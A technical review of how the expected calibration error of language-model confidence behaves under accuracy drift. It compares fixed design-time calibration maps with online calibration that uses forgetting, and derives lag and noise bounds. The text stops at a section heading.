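# Expected calibration error of language model confidence under drift: forgetting compared with design-time calibration

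## Language model confidence, expected calibration error and drift

Language models sometimes give wrong answers, so people and programs that rely on them want to know the probability that each answer is correct. A model's confidence is an estimate of this probability, between 0 and 1. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the mismatch. Raw confidence tends to be too high, and a correction based on past confidence and outcomes can lower it. But accuracy changes over time, which is known as drift. A model that was right 90% of the time in March may be right 50% of the time in September, and its confidence may not fall to match.

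### Where confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, and researchers call the result verbalized confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models for a best guess and for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was right. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) asked models for a piece of code and then for their confidence in it, from 0 to 100.

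Token probabilities give another measure of confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before adding one to the text. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer does not score low merely because it is long. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Outsiders can compute this score only if the provider returns the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them.

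Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers needs no such access. If a model answers the same question four times and three of the answers agree, the confidence is 0.75. The intuition in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is that a confident model should give consistent answers, though a model can also be consistently wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement with stated confidence by grouping several sampled answers by meaning and averaging the stated confidences in the largest group.

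On identical answers, Kim and Kang found an average ECE of 43.3 percentage points for stated confidence and about 30 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Their mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a confidence. ECE was near 31 points in both cases, because the probabilities were too low after the bare question and too high after the longer prompt. According to the review in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), alignment tuning can degrade the calibration of token probabilities, and prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

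### Expected calibration error

Write *f*(*X*) for the confidence in the answer to question *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define perfect calibration as E[*Y* | *f*(*X*)] = *f*(*X*): of all the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The exact ECE is the average distance between the two sides of that equation. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, though, so in practice researchers sort them into bins:

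$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. Armstrong and Kim and Kang both use ten equal-width bins. The ten invented answers below fall into three of these bins.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
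|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.92 right, 0.94 right, 0.96 wrong, 0.98 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72 right, 0.74 wrong, 0.76 wrong, 0.78 right | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.54 right, 0.56 right | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The last column sums to 0.27, an ECE of 27 points.

With two bins instead of ten, every answer falls in the upper bin, where mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70. ECE drops to 9 points because the two underconfident answers cancel part of the overconfidence of the other eight. On larger samples, the choice often matters less. When Kim and Kang switched between ECE estimators, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by only 0.5 to 2.7 points, whereas changing the text before the answer shifted it by 28.7 points.

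Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which even the exact ECE is unstable. Suppose three quarters of events happen and the forecast is 0.75 for all of them, so ECE is zero. Slightly lowering the forecast for the events that will happen and slightly raising it for those that will not makes the two groups distinguishable. Their true probabilities are then 1 and 0, so ECE jumps to 37.5 points.

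Small samples inflate the estimate of expected calibration error. If four answers each have confidence 0.75 and a 0.75 probability of being right, calibration is perfect, but their accuracy will usually differ from 0.75 by chance. Because the formula takes absolute values, differences in opposite directions do not cancel, and the measured gap averages about 16 percentage points. With 100 such answers, it still averages about 3.4 points.

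ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy. An oracle that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has an ECE of zero, but so does a constant score of 0.5, which is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Assigning 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones separates them perfectly, yet gives an ECE of 25 points.

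The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0), ranks these sensibly, giving 0 to the oracle, 0.0625 to the 0.75/0.25 score and 0.25 to the constant. Under drift, however, it can worsen while calibration stays perfect. A constant confidence that exactly matches accuracy scores 0.09 when accuracy is 0.9 and 0.25 when accuracy is 0.5. The Brier score can therefore supplement ECE but not replace it. Smooth ECE, a newer variant, replaces the bins with a weighted average that slides along the confidence scale, with a width that the data determine. This removes the choice of bins, but as Subramani and colleagues point out, the oracle and the constant 0.5 both still score zero.

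### Why accuracy changes

**The mix of questions changes.** Armstrong gave the same 18 models two sets of Python programming tasks, HumanEval and the hard subset of BigCodeBench. The ECE of their raw confidence was 12.80 points on HumanEval and 72.72 on BigCodeBench. A vote among the models, weighted by that confidence, picked a correct program for 94.5% of the HumanEval tasks and 13.9% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Calibration varies with subject as well as difficulty. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4's confidence before solving logic problems had an ECE of 48.3 points, while the errors were lower for trivia questions. If a service's users moved from trivia to logic, its calibration would worsen even if the model stayed the same.

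**A provider can change a hosted model without changing the name that programs use to call it.** Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that the name deepseek-chat has stayed in service since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Only two of the nine providers they examined publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. To estimate how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Some of these output changes may not have affected accuracy. Requesting a fixed version helps only partly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents changed behaviour under an identifier that the vendor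 describes as a frozen snapshot.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports a measured loss of quality. On April 16, 2026, the company added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep responses short. Later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The instruction did not affect customers who called the same models directly through the API, so calibration data from Claude Code would have been misleading for the API, and vice versa.

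Confidence may not change noticeably when a different model or configuration starts answering under the same name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes six days in September 2026 when this apparently happened with Sonnet 5. The wording of the answers changed on exactly those days, but confidence in the ratings did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a very small test in which Gemini classified 7 of 12 tasks correctly on both of two dates, though its classifications of individual tasks had changed.

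A model in service becomes less accurate as its users ask about newer events. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked models to give the quarterly earnings per share of 50 companies from memory. Each model stayed fixed while the dates of the results varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got 87.33% right for results published before its financial knowledge began to decline and 31.33% for results published after the decline had ended. An older control model lost about 9 points on the same questions, so the later quarters were somewhat harder in themselves, but this leaves nearly 47 points of GPT-5.6-Sol's drop unexplained by difficulty.

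Confidence is a poor guide to whether a model's knowledge is outdated. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether existing measures of correctness, uncertainty and consistency could identify facts that had changed since a model's training. The measures' AUROC, the probability that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, was 0.49 to 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B still produced claims of knowledge for seven quarters after its factual accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 did better, as its claims of knowledge and its accuracy both dropped off in the third quarter of 2024.

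The measured decline depends partly on the type of question. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight frontier models and found no loss of accuracy after the training cutoff on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but it did find a loss on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers.

### Abrupt shift and gradual drift

Accuracy can shift abruptly, in a single jump, or drift gradually, changing a little with each of many observations. A new system prompt or a swapped model produces a jump, which sometimes reverses within days, as happened at Anthropic. Ageing knowledge can produce either pattern. Li and colleagues measured Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy at 37.0% on financial facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on those from February, though the date of this drop is uncertain because fewer than half of their resampled question sets reproduced it exactly. Claude Haiku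 5.5 began to decline with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only with those from June 2026. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also provides evidence of gradual drift. Models predicted text worse the further its year was from the year of their training data, and the loss grew faster towards the future than towards the past.

The drift rate that matters for a correction that learns from outcomes is δ, the change in true accuracy per observation. Suppose accuracy falls by 20 percentage points over eight months. Then δ is 0.000025 for a service that checks 1,000 answers a month and 0.0025, a hundred times higher, for one that checks ten.

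### Pooled and windowed ECE

Under drift, ECE computed once over a whole stream (pooled ECE) can also miss calibration errors, and no choice of bins fixes this. Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, all with confidence 0.7, and its accuracy is 0.9 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. All the answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.7, so pooled ECE is zero. Yet the confidence was 20 percentage points too low for the first thousand answers and 20 points too high for the second thousand.

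Windowed ECE, computed separately over short stretches of answers, reveals this. Ten windows of 200 answers each show an error of about 20 points. The result depends on where the windows fall, because a window split evenly across the jump would again read near zero. It also depends on their length, because a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7 shows an error of about 2.6 points in a window of 200 answers by chance alone, and about 8 points in a window of 20. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure, computing ECE on the labelled answers available at each moment and tracking how far it departs from its value under normal conditions.

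Armstrong's ECE pools the answers of up to 18 models into the same ten bins, so one model's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence. Pooling over time has the same effect.

### Design-time and online calibration

A calibration map is a function that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. Design-time calibration fits the map once, on held-out answers with known outcomes, and keeps it fixed during use. There are three standard ways to fit the map.

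- Temperature scaling divides the model's scores, before their conversion into probabilities, by one fitted number. For a single confidence, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1).
- Platt scaling passes the score through a logistic, S-shaped curve with a fitted slope and intercept, so it can shift confidence up or down as well as flatten it.
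- Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. Fitted on the ten answers in the table, it would turn 0.95 into 0.75.

Any such map corrects later confidences using the accuracy from the fitting period, even if accuracy has since changed. Online calibration updates the map as outcomes arrive, correcting each answer's confidence before using that answer's outcome to change the map. Some online rules weight all past outcomes equally, while others use forgetting, which gives recent outcomes more weight, for instance through an exponentially weighted average.

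## Why a correction fitted once stays wrong after a shift

When the accuracy at a given confidence value changes, a calibration map fitted once becomes wrong by the size of the change, and continuing to use the map does not correct the error.

### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It gets 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones. During fitting, 80% of the questions are easy, so accuracy is (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.45) = 0.85. A perfectly fitted correction changes 0.9 to 0.85, which reduces ECE from 5 percentage points to zero.

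Later, only 20% of the questions are easy. Accuracy is now (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.45) = 0.55, but the map still turns 0.9 into 0.85, which is 30 percentage points too high. The model answers each kind of question as accurately as before and gives the same confidence, so someone watching only the confidence scores would not notice the shift.

### The gap formula

Let η_P(*s*) be the probability that an answer with raw confidence *s* is correct when the map is fitted, and η_Q(*s*) the same probability after the shift. In the example, η_P(0.9) = 0.85 and η_Q(0.9) = 0.55. A perfectly fitted map replaces *s* with η_P(*s*). The map's ECE on the new data follows in three steps.

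1. Take all the new answers with the same corrected confidence *c*. They may come from several raw values, each with η_P(*s*) = *c*. The share that is correct is the average of η_Q(*s*) over these answers.
2. The gap between accuracy and confidence at *c* is therefore the average of η_Q(*s*) − η_P(*s*) over the same answers.
3. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Applying this at every *c* and averaging over all the new answers gives the bound:

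$$\mathrm{ECE}_Q\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,\bigl|\,\eta_Q(S)-\eta_P(S)\,\bigr|$$

Here *S* is the raw confidence of a randomly chosen new answer. If the map is one-to-one, each corrected value comes from a single raw value, so no errors can cancel and the two sides are equal. Otherwise, errors at raw values that share a corrected value can cancel, making ECE smaller than the right-hand side. For example, suppose the map turns both 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.6, and the two raw values are equally common. If accuracy then rises to 0.7 for one and falls to 0.5 for the other, the right-hand side is 10 points but ECE is zero.

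In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a lower bound on the calibration error of any map, equal to the difference between overall accuracy and mean corrected confidence. In the example with easy and hard questions, both bounds equal 30 points.

Real maps are fitted to limited data, which adds an error of at most the average distance between the fitted map and η_P. More fitting data shrinks this added error but does not reduce the error caused by the shift. With 1,000 fitting answers, the corrected value in the example would usually be within about 2 points of 0.85, so the error after the shift would be between 28 and 32 points. With a million answers, it would be almost exactly 30 points.

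The correction doesn't improve with time, because its formula has no term for the time since the shift. It becomes right again only if the old accuracy returns, which could happen if a provider reverses a faulty update.

### When a fixed map survives

The gap is zero if only the frequency of each confidence value changes, while accuracy at each value stays the same. A second model might give 0.98 to the easy questions and 0.7 to the hard ones, with the same accuracy on each as before. Its correction map turns 0.98 into 0.95 and 0.7 into 0.45, and these values match accuracy for any mix of easy and hard questions. The shift still lowers overall accuracy from 0.85 to 0.55, but it lowers mean corrected confidence by the same amount.

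Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that calibration then carries over if and only if the average true probability at each confidence value is the same for the old and new inputs. In the paper's example, the input is a single number, centred on −0.5 before the shift and on 0.5 after it. Confidence and true probability both depend only on the number's distance from zero. Inputs of −1 and 1 both have a confidence of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5, so calibration isn't affected when −1 becomes rarer and 1 more common.

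Knowing whether accuracy fell or held steady is therefore not enough to tell whether a map still works. Suppose that during fitting a map outputs 0.75 for 90% of answers and 0.25 for the rest, and that accuracy at each output matches it, giving 70% overall. After the shift, the two outputs are equally common. Overall accuracy falls to 50% whether the accuracy at each output stays the same or the two accuracies swap, but ECE is zero in the first case and 50 points in the second. Afrin and Shihab prove that such pairs of cases exist, and their measurements suggest that the problem matters in practice. The change in accuracy correlated only weakly with how badly maps transferred (0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

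Language models rarely meet the condition, because they often give the same confidence to questions of very different difficulty. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, includes an extreme case. One of its comparison models, with 30 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not good calibration. It got 83.3% of a set of maths problems right, but only 5.1% of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The reported accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence of about 0.99 on both. A map fitted on the maths problems would have lowered this to about 0.83, still 78 points too high on SimpleQA.

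Even if a model perfectly separated easy questions from hard ones, a correction fitted once would remain valid only under changes in the mix of the two. If the provider replaces the model, or the model's knowledge becomes outdated, accuracy on the same kind of question changes, and so does the accuracy at each confidence value.

If only the mix has changed, reweighting the old data can give a new map without new labels. In the example, easy questions are now a quarter as common and hard ones four times as common, so weighting the old outcomes by 0.25 and 4 gives (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 4 × 0.45) = 0.55, the right answer. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that calibration guarantees survive this kind of shift when the weights are known and bounded. In practice, someone has to estimate the weights from the text of the questions, which may not show what makes them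 hard for the model. Afrin and Shihab show that without some assumption about what has stayed the same, no method that uses only unlabelled new data can guarantee calibration. For any such method, there are two situations that look identical without labels, and its error is at least 25 points in one of them.

### How the standard maps fail

In the example, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and histogram binning all lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.85, and all are off by 30 percentage points after the shift. The table lists each method's fitted setting and the setting it would need for the new mix. The last column shows what each method would do if the model also began to give some answers a confidence of 0.6, which did not appear in the fitting data.

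| Map | Fitted setting | Setting needed after the shift | 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | temperature 1.27 | temperature 10.9 | 0.58 |
| Platt scaling, slope 1 | intercept −0.46 | intercept −2.00 | 0.49 |
| Histogram binning | 0.85 for the top bin | 0.55 for the top bin | no fitted value |

Temperature scaling also cannot move a confidence across 0.5, only towards it or away from it, because it divides the log-odds by a positive number. If every question were hard, accuracy would be 0.45, and even a refitted temperature could not lower a confidence of 0.9 to that level.

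Platt scaling can move a confidence across 0.5 because its intercept shifts every confidence in the same direction. But the intercept partly reflects how often answers were right in the fitting data, so the correction keeps using that base rate after it has changed. If the fitting data contain only one confidence value, they don't determine the slope and intercept separately. Many slope and intercept pairs map 0.9 to 0.85, for example, but each pair maps every other value differently.

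**Histogram binning** can fit any pattern of accuracy across bins, including one where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. But each bin keeps the accuracy measured during fitting, and a bin that was empty then has no value.

### When a fixed correction is worse than none

After the shift in the example, the raw confidence of 0.9 would be 35 points too high, so the stale map, whose output is 30 points too high, is still slightly better than no correction. With the reverse shift, the stale map makes the error larger. A map fitted when 20% of questions are easy turns 0.9 into 0.55. If the share of easy questions then rises to 80%, accuracy is 0.85, so the corrected confidence is 30 points too low, while the raw confidence would be only 5 points too high.

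Even a modest shift can make a fixed correction harmful. When the model reports only one confidence value, this happens whenever the new accuracy is closer to the raw confidence than to the corrected one. The original map lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.85, so it does harm once accuracy passes the midpoint, 0.875. The model reaches that accuracy when 85% of questions are easy, so a rise from 80% to 90% easy questions is enough to cross the threshold.

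In image classifiers, a correction fitted before a shift can lower or raise ECE after it. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fitted corrections on clean images and tested them on distorted ones. Temperature scaling lowered average ECE for nine of eleven networks and raised it for two. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function, raised it for seven. The worst case was MobileNetv2, a small network whose ECE was 6.3 points with no correction, 14.3 with temperature scaling and 18.1 with isotonic regression. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections can still worsen the calibration of newer vision models under severe shifts.

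Afrin and Shihab ran the broadest test of transfer for language models, using thirteen judges (models that assess other models' answers) and eight domains, including maths, code and summarization. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted calibration maps on one domain and applied them to another, for 1,176 transfers in all. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new one. Each test set had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

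A fixed correction often helps less after a shift. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly reduced Mistral-7B's overconfidence on data unlike the fitting data, and its high-confidence answers remained overconfident.

### Shifts of language and subject

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested the same kind of map with and without a shift. They ran nine reasoning models on two sets of maths problems, and six of those models on three sets of general and science questions. They used an isotonic map to correct each answer's token probability. They fitted the map without labels, using whether a second answer from the same model agreed with the first. For the shifted tests, they fitted the map on one question set and applied it to another of the same type.

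| ECE in percentage points | Raw token probability | Map fitted on the same set | Map fitted on another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| General and science questions | 29 | 9.4 | 18.0 |

The error roughly doubled for the questions and tripled for maths, where the map ended up worse than no correction. The two maths sets, GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath, differ greatly in difficulty for some of the models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, got 86.9% of GSM8K right and 46.0% of PolyMath. Part of the error in both columns comes from models that repeat the same wrong answer, because the maps predict agreement rather than correctness. This also happens without a shift, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

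A change of language harmed calibration less. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the map on some of PolyMath's eight languages and tested it on others, ECE was 8.1 points, compared with 13.5 for raw token probabilities.

Measuring agreement afresh for each new answer avoided the problem, because this method fits nothing in advance and so has no stored accuracy to go out of date. With 100 extra samples per question, the share that agreed had an ECE of 3.7 points on maths in the ordinary tests and 3.5 in the shifted ones. However, the extra samples require more computation, and the error was about 14 points on the general and science questions in both kinds of test.

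### A predictor applied to a new agent

Outcome predictors for AI agents face a shift whenever they are applied to a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a predictor that reads the first steps of a coding run and estimates the probability that it will succeed. If the estimated probability of success or of failure reaches 0.95, the run can stop early, which saves money. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Cao trained the predictor and its Platt scaling on nine agents and applied them to the tenth, holding out each agent in turn.

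Across all ten agents, mean confidence in predictions of success was 96.6%, only 1.9 points too high, but for gpt-5-mini it was 18.6 points too high. Of the 235 runs that the predictor marked as near-certain successes, 78.3% succeeded.

Most of the error came from a change in what the predictor's scores meant for gpt-5-mini, which a correction for the agent's lower overall success rate can't repair. When Cao adjusted every confidence for the agent's true success rate, the gap shrank only to 14.2 points, even though this amounts to correcting the intercept with information that nobody would have in advance.

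The failure was limited to some agents. When one predictor scored two unseen agents at a time, the median difference between their errors was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure, below Cao's preset threshold of 5. On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the predictor never reached the threshold for success on gpt-5-mini, so this result remains untested elsewhere. A fixed map may transfer well to most new agents but badly to one or two, which can't be identified from the average.

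### Confidence trained into the model

Some developers train the model itself to give calibrated confidence. This uses no separate map, but it still ties confidence to accuracy on a particular set of questions. Finlay and colleagues rewarded two models for accurate confidence on maths problems, before and after reasoning, then tested the final confidence on other subjects. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) while keeping its confidence close to that of an earlier, less overconfident stage of training. The first row for each model shows the subject it was trained on.

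| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE with calibration training | ECE without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Maths | 78.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| | TriviaQA | 63.0 | 8.2 | 27.6 |
| | SimpleQA | 5.0 | 29.6 | 72.0 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Maths | 81.7 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| | GPQA | 58.0 | 2.5 | 24.8 |
| | TriviaQA | 57.0 | 11.1 | 29.8 |
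| | SimpleQA | 4.9 | 39.9 | 88.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama3-8B | ARC-Easy | 92.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| | SciQ (science exam questions) | 92.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 77.6 | 9.3 | 18.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 73.1 | 12.5 | 25.4 |

Calibration training lowered ECE in every row, but ECE still grew on unfamiliar subjects, up to 18-fold for the 30B model on SimpleQA. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its ECE on the same maths questions, which biases the first row's ECE downward.

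The 30B model was about as well calibrated on GPQA as on maths. Its accuracy was nearly 24 points lower on GPQA, but its ECE was only 0.3 points higher, so it must have lowered its confidence by about the right amount. It failed to do this on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on GPQA. Neither the size of the accuracy drop nor good calibration on one new subject reliably predicts calibration on another.

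### When the ranking breaks down

In the examples so far, confidence still carries some information about which answers are right, and a new map could recover it. Sometimes that information is lost too. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, asked Qwen2.5-32B multiple-choice medical questions, hoping to use its confidence to decide when to look up the medical literature. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

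On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the model got 72.2% right. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.781. On MedXpertQA's specialist questions, the model got 14.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing among ten options. The AUROC there was 0.506, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot repair this, because they keep answers in the same order of confidence and so leave AUROC unchanged. She and colleagues tried more elaborate corrections, including reversing the order and weighting questions by their similarity to MedQA, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507. If accuracy is about the same at every confidence value, the best calibrated output is a constant of about 0.15, which does not help in choosing the answers to check.

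The authors repeated the test on five newer models, asking each to state its confidence on 200 questions from each set. For three of them the ranking clearly deteriorated, with AUROC falling from 0.869 to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.842 to 0.538 for GLM-5.1 and from 0.815 to 0.532 for MiniMax-M2.5. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already near chance on MedQA, at 0.542 and 0.461, so they are weak evidence that the harder questions caused the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 96% of the MedQA questions right, which leaves only eight wrong answers for estimating its AUROC.

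## How drift rate and smoothing bound the calibration error

Online calibration with forgetting replaces a model's raw confidence with a weighted average of its recent accuracy. When accuracy drifts, this average lags behind because it includes older outcomes (tracking lag). It also fluctuates by chance because it effectively averages only a few outcomes (estimation noise). A larger smoothing rate α reduces the lag but increases the noise. The sum of the two errors is an upper bound on ECE, and the α that minimizes this bound can be calculated if the drift rate is known.

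Take answers from one model that all have the same raw confidence. Let θ_t be the true probability that answer *t* is correct, and let *X_t* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After each outcome, the running average of accuracy becomes

$$a_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_{t-1}+\alpha X_t$$

With α = 0.04 and an average of 0.80, a right answer raises the average to 0.808 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.768. The corrected confidence for answer *t* is *a*_{t−1}, because the outcome of answer *t* is not yet known.

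### Tracking lag under linear drift

If accuracy falls by δ with every answer, the average is too high. We can derive the size of the expected gap in three steps.

1. Call the gap *d* just before an outcome arrives. The update moves the average a fraction α of the way towards current accuracy, so a gap of (1 − α)*d* remains.
2. Accuracy then falls by another δ, and the gap before the next outcome is (1 − α)*d* + δ.
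3. The gap stops growing when each update removes as much as the drift adds, so that α*d* = δ.

The lag is therefore δ/α when the average is used to predict the next outcome. Just after an update, the lag is smaller by δ, or δ(1 − α)/α. If accuracy rises instead, the lags are the same size but the average is too low.

The same result follows from the ages of the outcomes. An outcome that is *k* updates old has weight α(1 − α)^k, so the weighted mean age is (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.04 the mean age is 24 updates, or 25 by the time the next answer arrives. If accuracy falls by 0.001 per answer, the corrected confidence is 0.025 too high, or 2.5 percentage points.

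The lag takes time to build up. If the average is right when the drift begins, the gap after *n* answers is (δ/α)(1 − (1 − α)^n), which at α = 0.04 reaches 87% of its final size after 50 answers. Linear drift must also end eventually, because accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, bound the lag without assuming a constant drift rate. They forecast whether an item will sell in a given period, which is also a yes-or-no outcome with a changing probability, and assume only that the probability never moves by more than δ per period. With a long history, their bound is the same δ(1 − α)/α.

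### Estimation noise

Even with constant accuracy, the average keeps moving with each right or wrong answer. The variance of a single outcome is *v* = θ(1 − θ), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and at most 0.25. For independent outcomes, the long-run standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha v}{2-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0.04 and *v* = 0.16, the noise is 5.7 points. More data doesn't reduce it, because each new outcome takes weight from older ones. Bai and Chu prove that an exponentially discounted mean of uncorrelated outcomes with equal variance keeps at least this much noise however long the history is. Under drift, *v* changes with accuracy, but the bound stays valid if *v* is set to its largest value over the period.

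A plain average of *M* outcomes has variance *v*/*M*, so the exponential average is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α outcomes. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) uses this number as the effective sample count in a regression method for drifting data. At α = 0.04, it is 49. The last 49 outcomes have a mean age of 24 updates, the same as in the exponential average, so a plain average of them would match it in both noise and lag.

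The expected size of the total error is at most the lag plus the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\theta_t-a_{t-1}|\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha v}{2-\alpha}}$$

### From tracking error to ECE

The tracking error compares confidence with the true probability at each moment, whereas ECE compares it with outcomes, grouped into bins. Write *c_t* for the corrected confidence of answer *t*. In any bin, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, multiplied by the number of answers, is the absolute value of the sum of *X_t* − *c_t*. Each of these differences splits into a tracking error and a chance error:

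$$X_t-c_t=(\theta_t-c_t)+(X_t-\theta_t)$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Applying this to the tracking errors and adding up the bins gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}|\theta_t-c_t|\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl|\sum_{t\in b}(X_t-\theta_t)\Bigr|$$

The first term is the average tracking error, whose expected value is at most the lag plus the noise. The second is sampling error, whose expected value is at most √(*vB*/*N*), where *B* is the number of bins in use. With *v* = 0.16 and ten bins, this bound is 4 points for 1,000 answers and 1.3 points for 10,000. If the average stays within three bins, the bound for 1,000 answers is 2.2 points.

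This step works only if the correction sets each answer's confidence before it receives that answer's outcome. The outcome then cannot influence which bin the answer falls into, and the chance errors in each bin have an expected sum of zero.

For a long stream, the sampling error vanishes and the sum of lag and noise bounds pooled ECE. The same inequality holds for windowed ECE, with *N* set to the window length, but the sampling error is larger. It can reach 4 points for 200 answers spread over two bins.

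The drift rate δ in the bound is measured per update of a single average, and a correction may keep several averages. Armstrong's method, MARGIN, keeps averages of accuracy and of stated confidence for each model in each of three confidence bands. It corrects a new confidence mainly by multiplying it by the ratio of average accuracy to average stated confidence. If accuracy in a band falls by 0.0001 with each answer the model gives, but only a tenth of the answers land in that band, then δ for the band is 0.001.

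The ratio also adds an error that the bound leaves out. The bound assumes that multiplying by the ratio gives the running accuracy, which is true when a band contains a single confidence value. If the values differ, the multiplication is correct only if accuracy is proportional to confidence within the band, which may be false even without drift.

### Why ECE can be much lower than the bound

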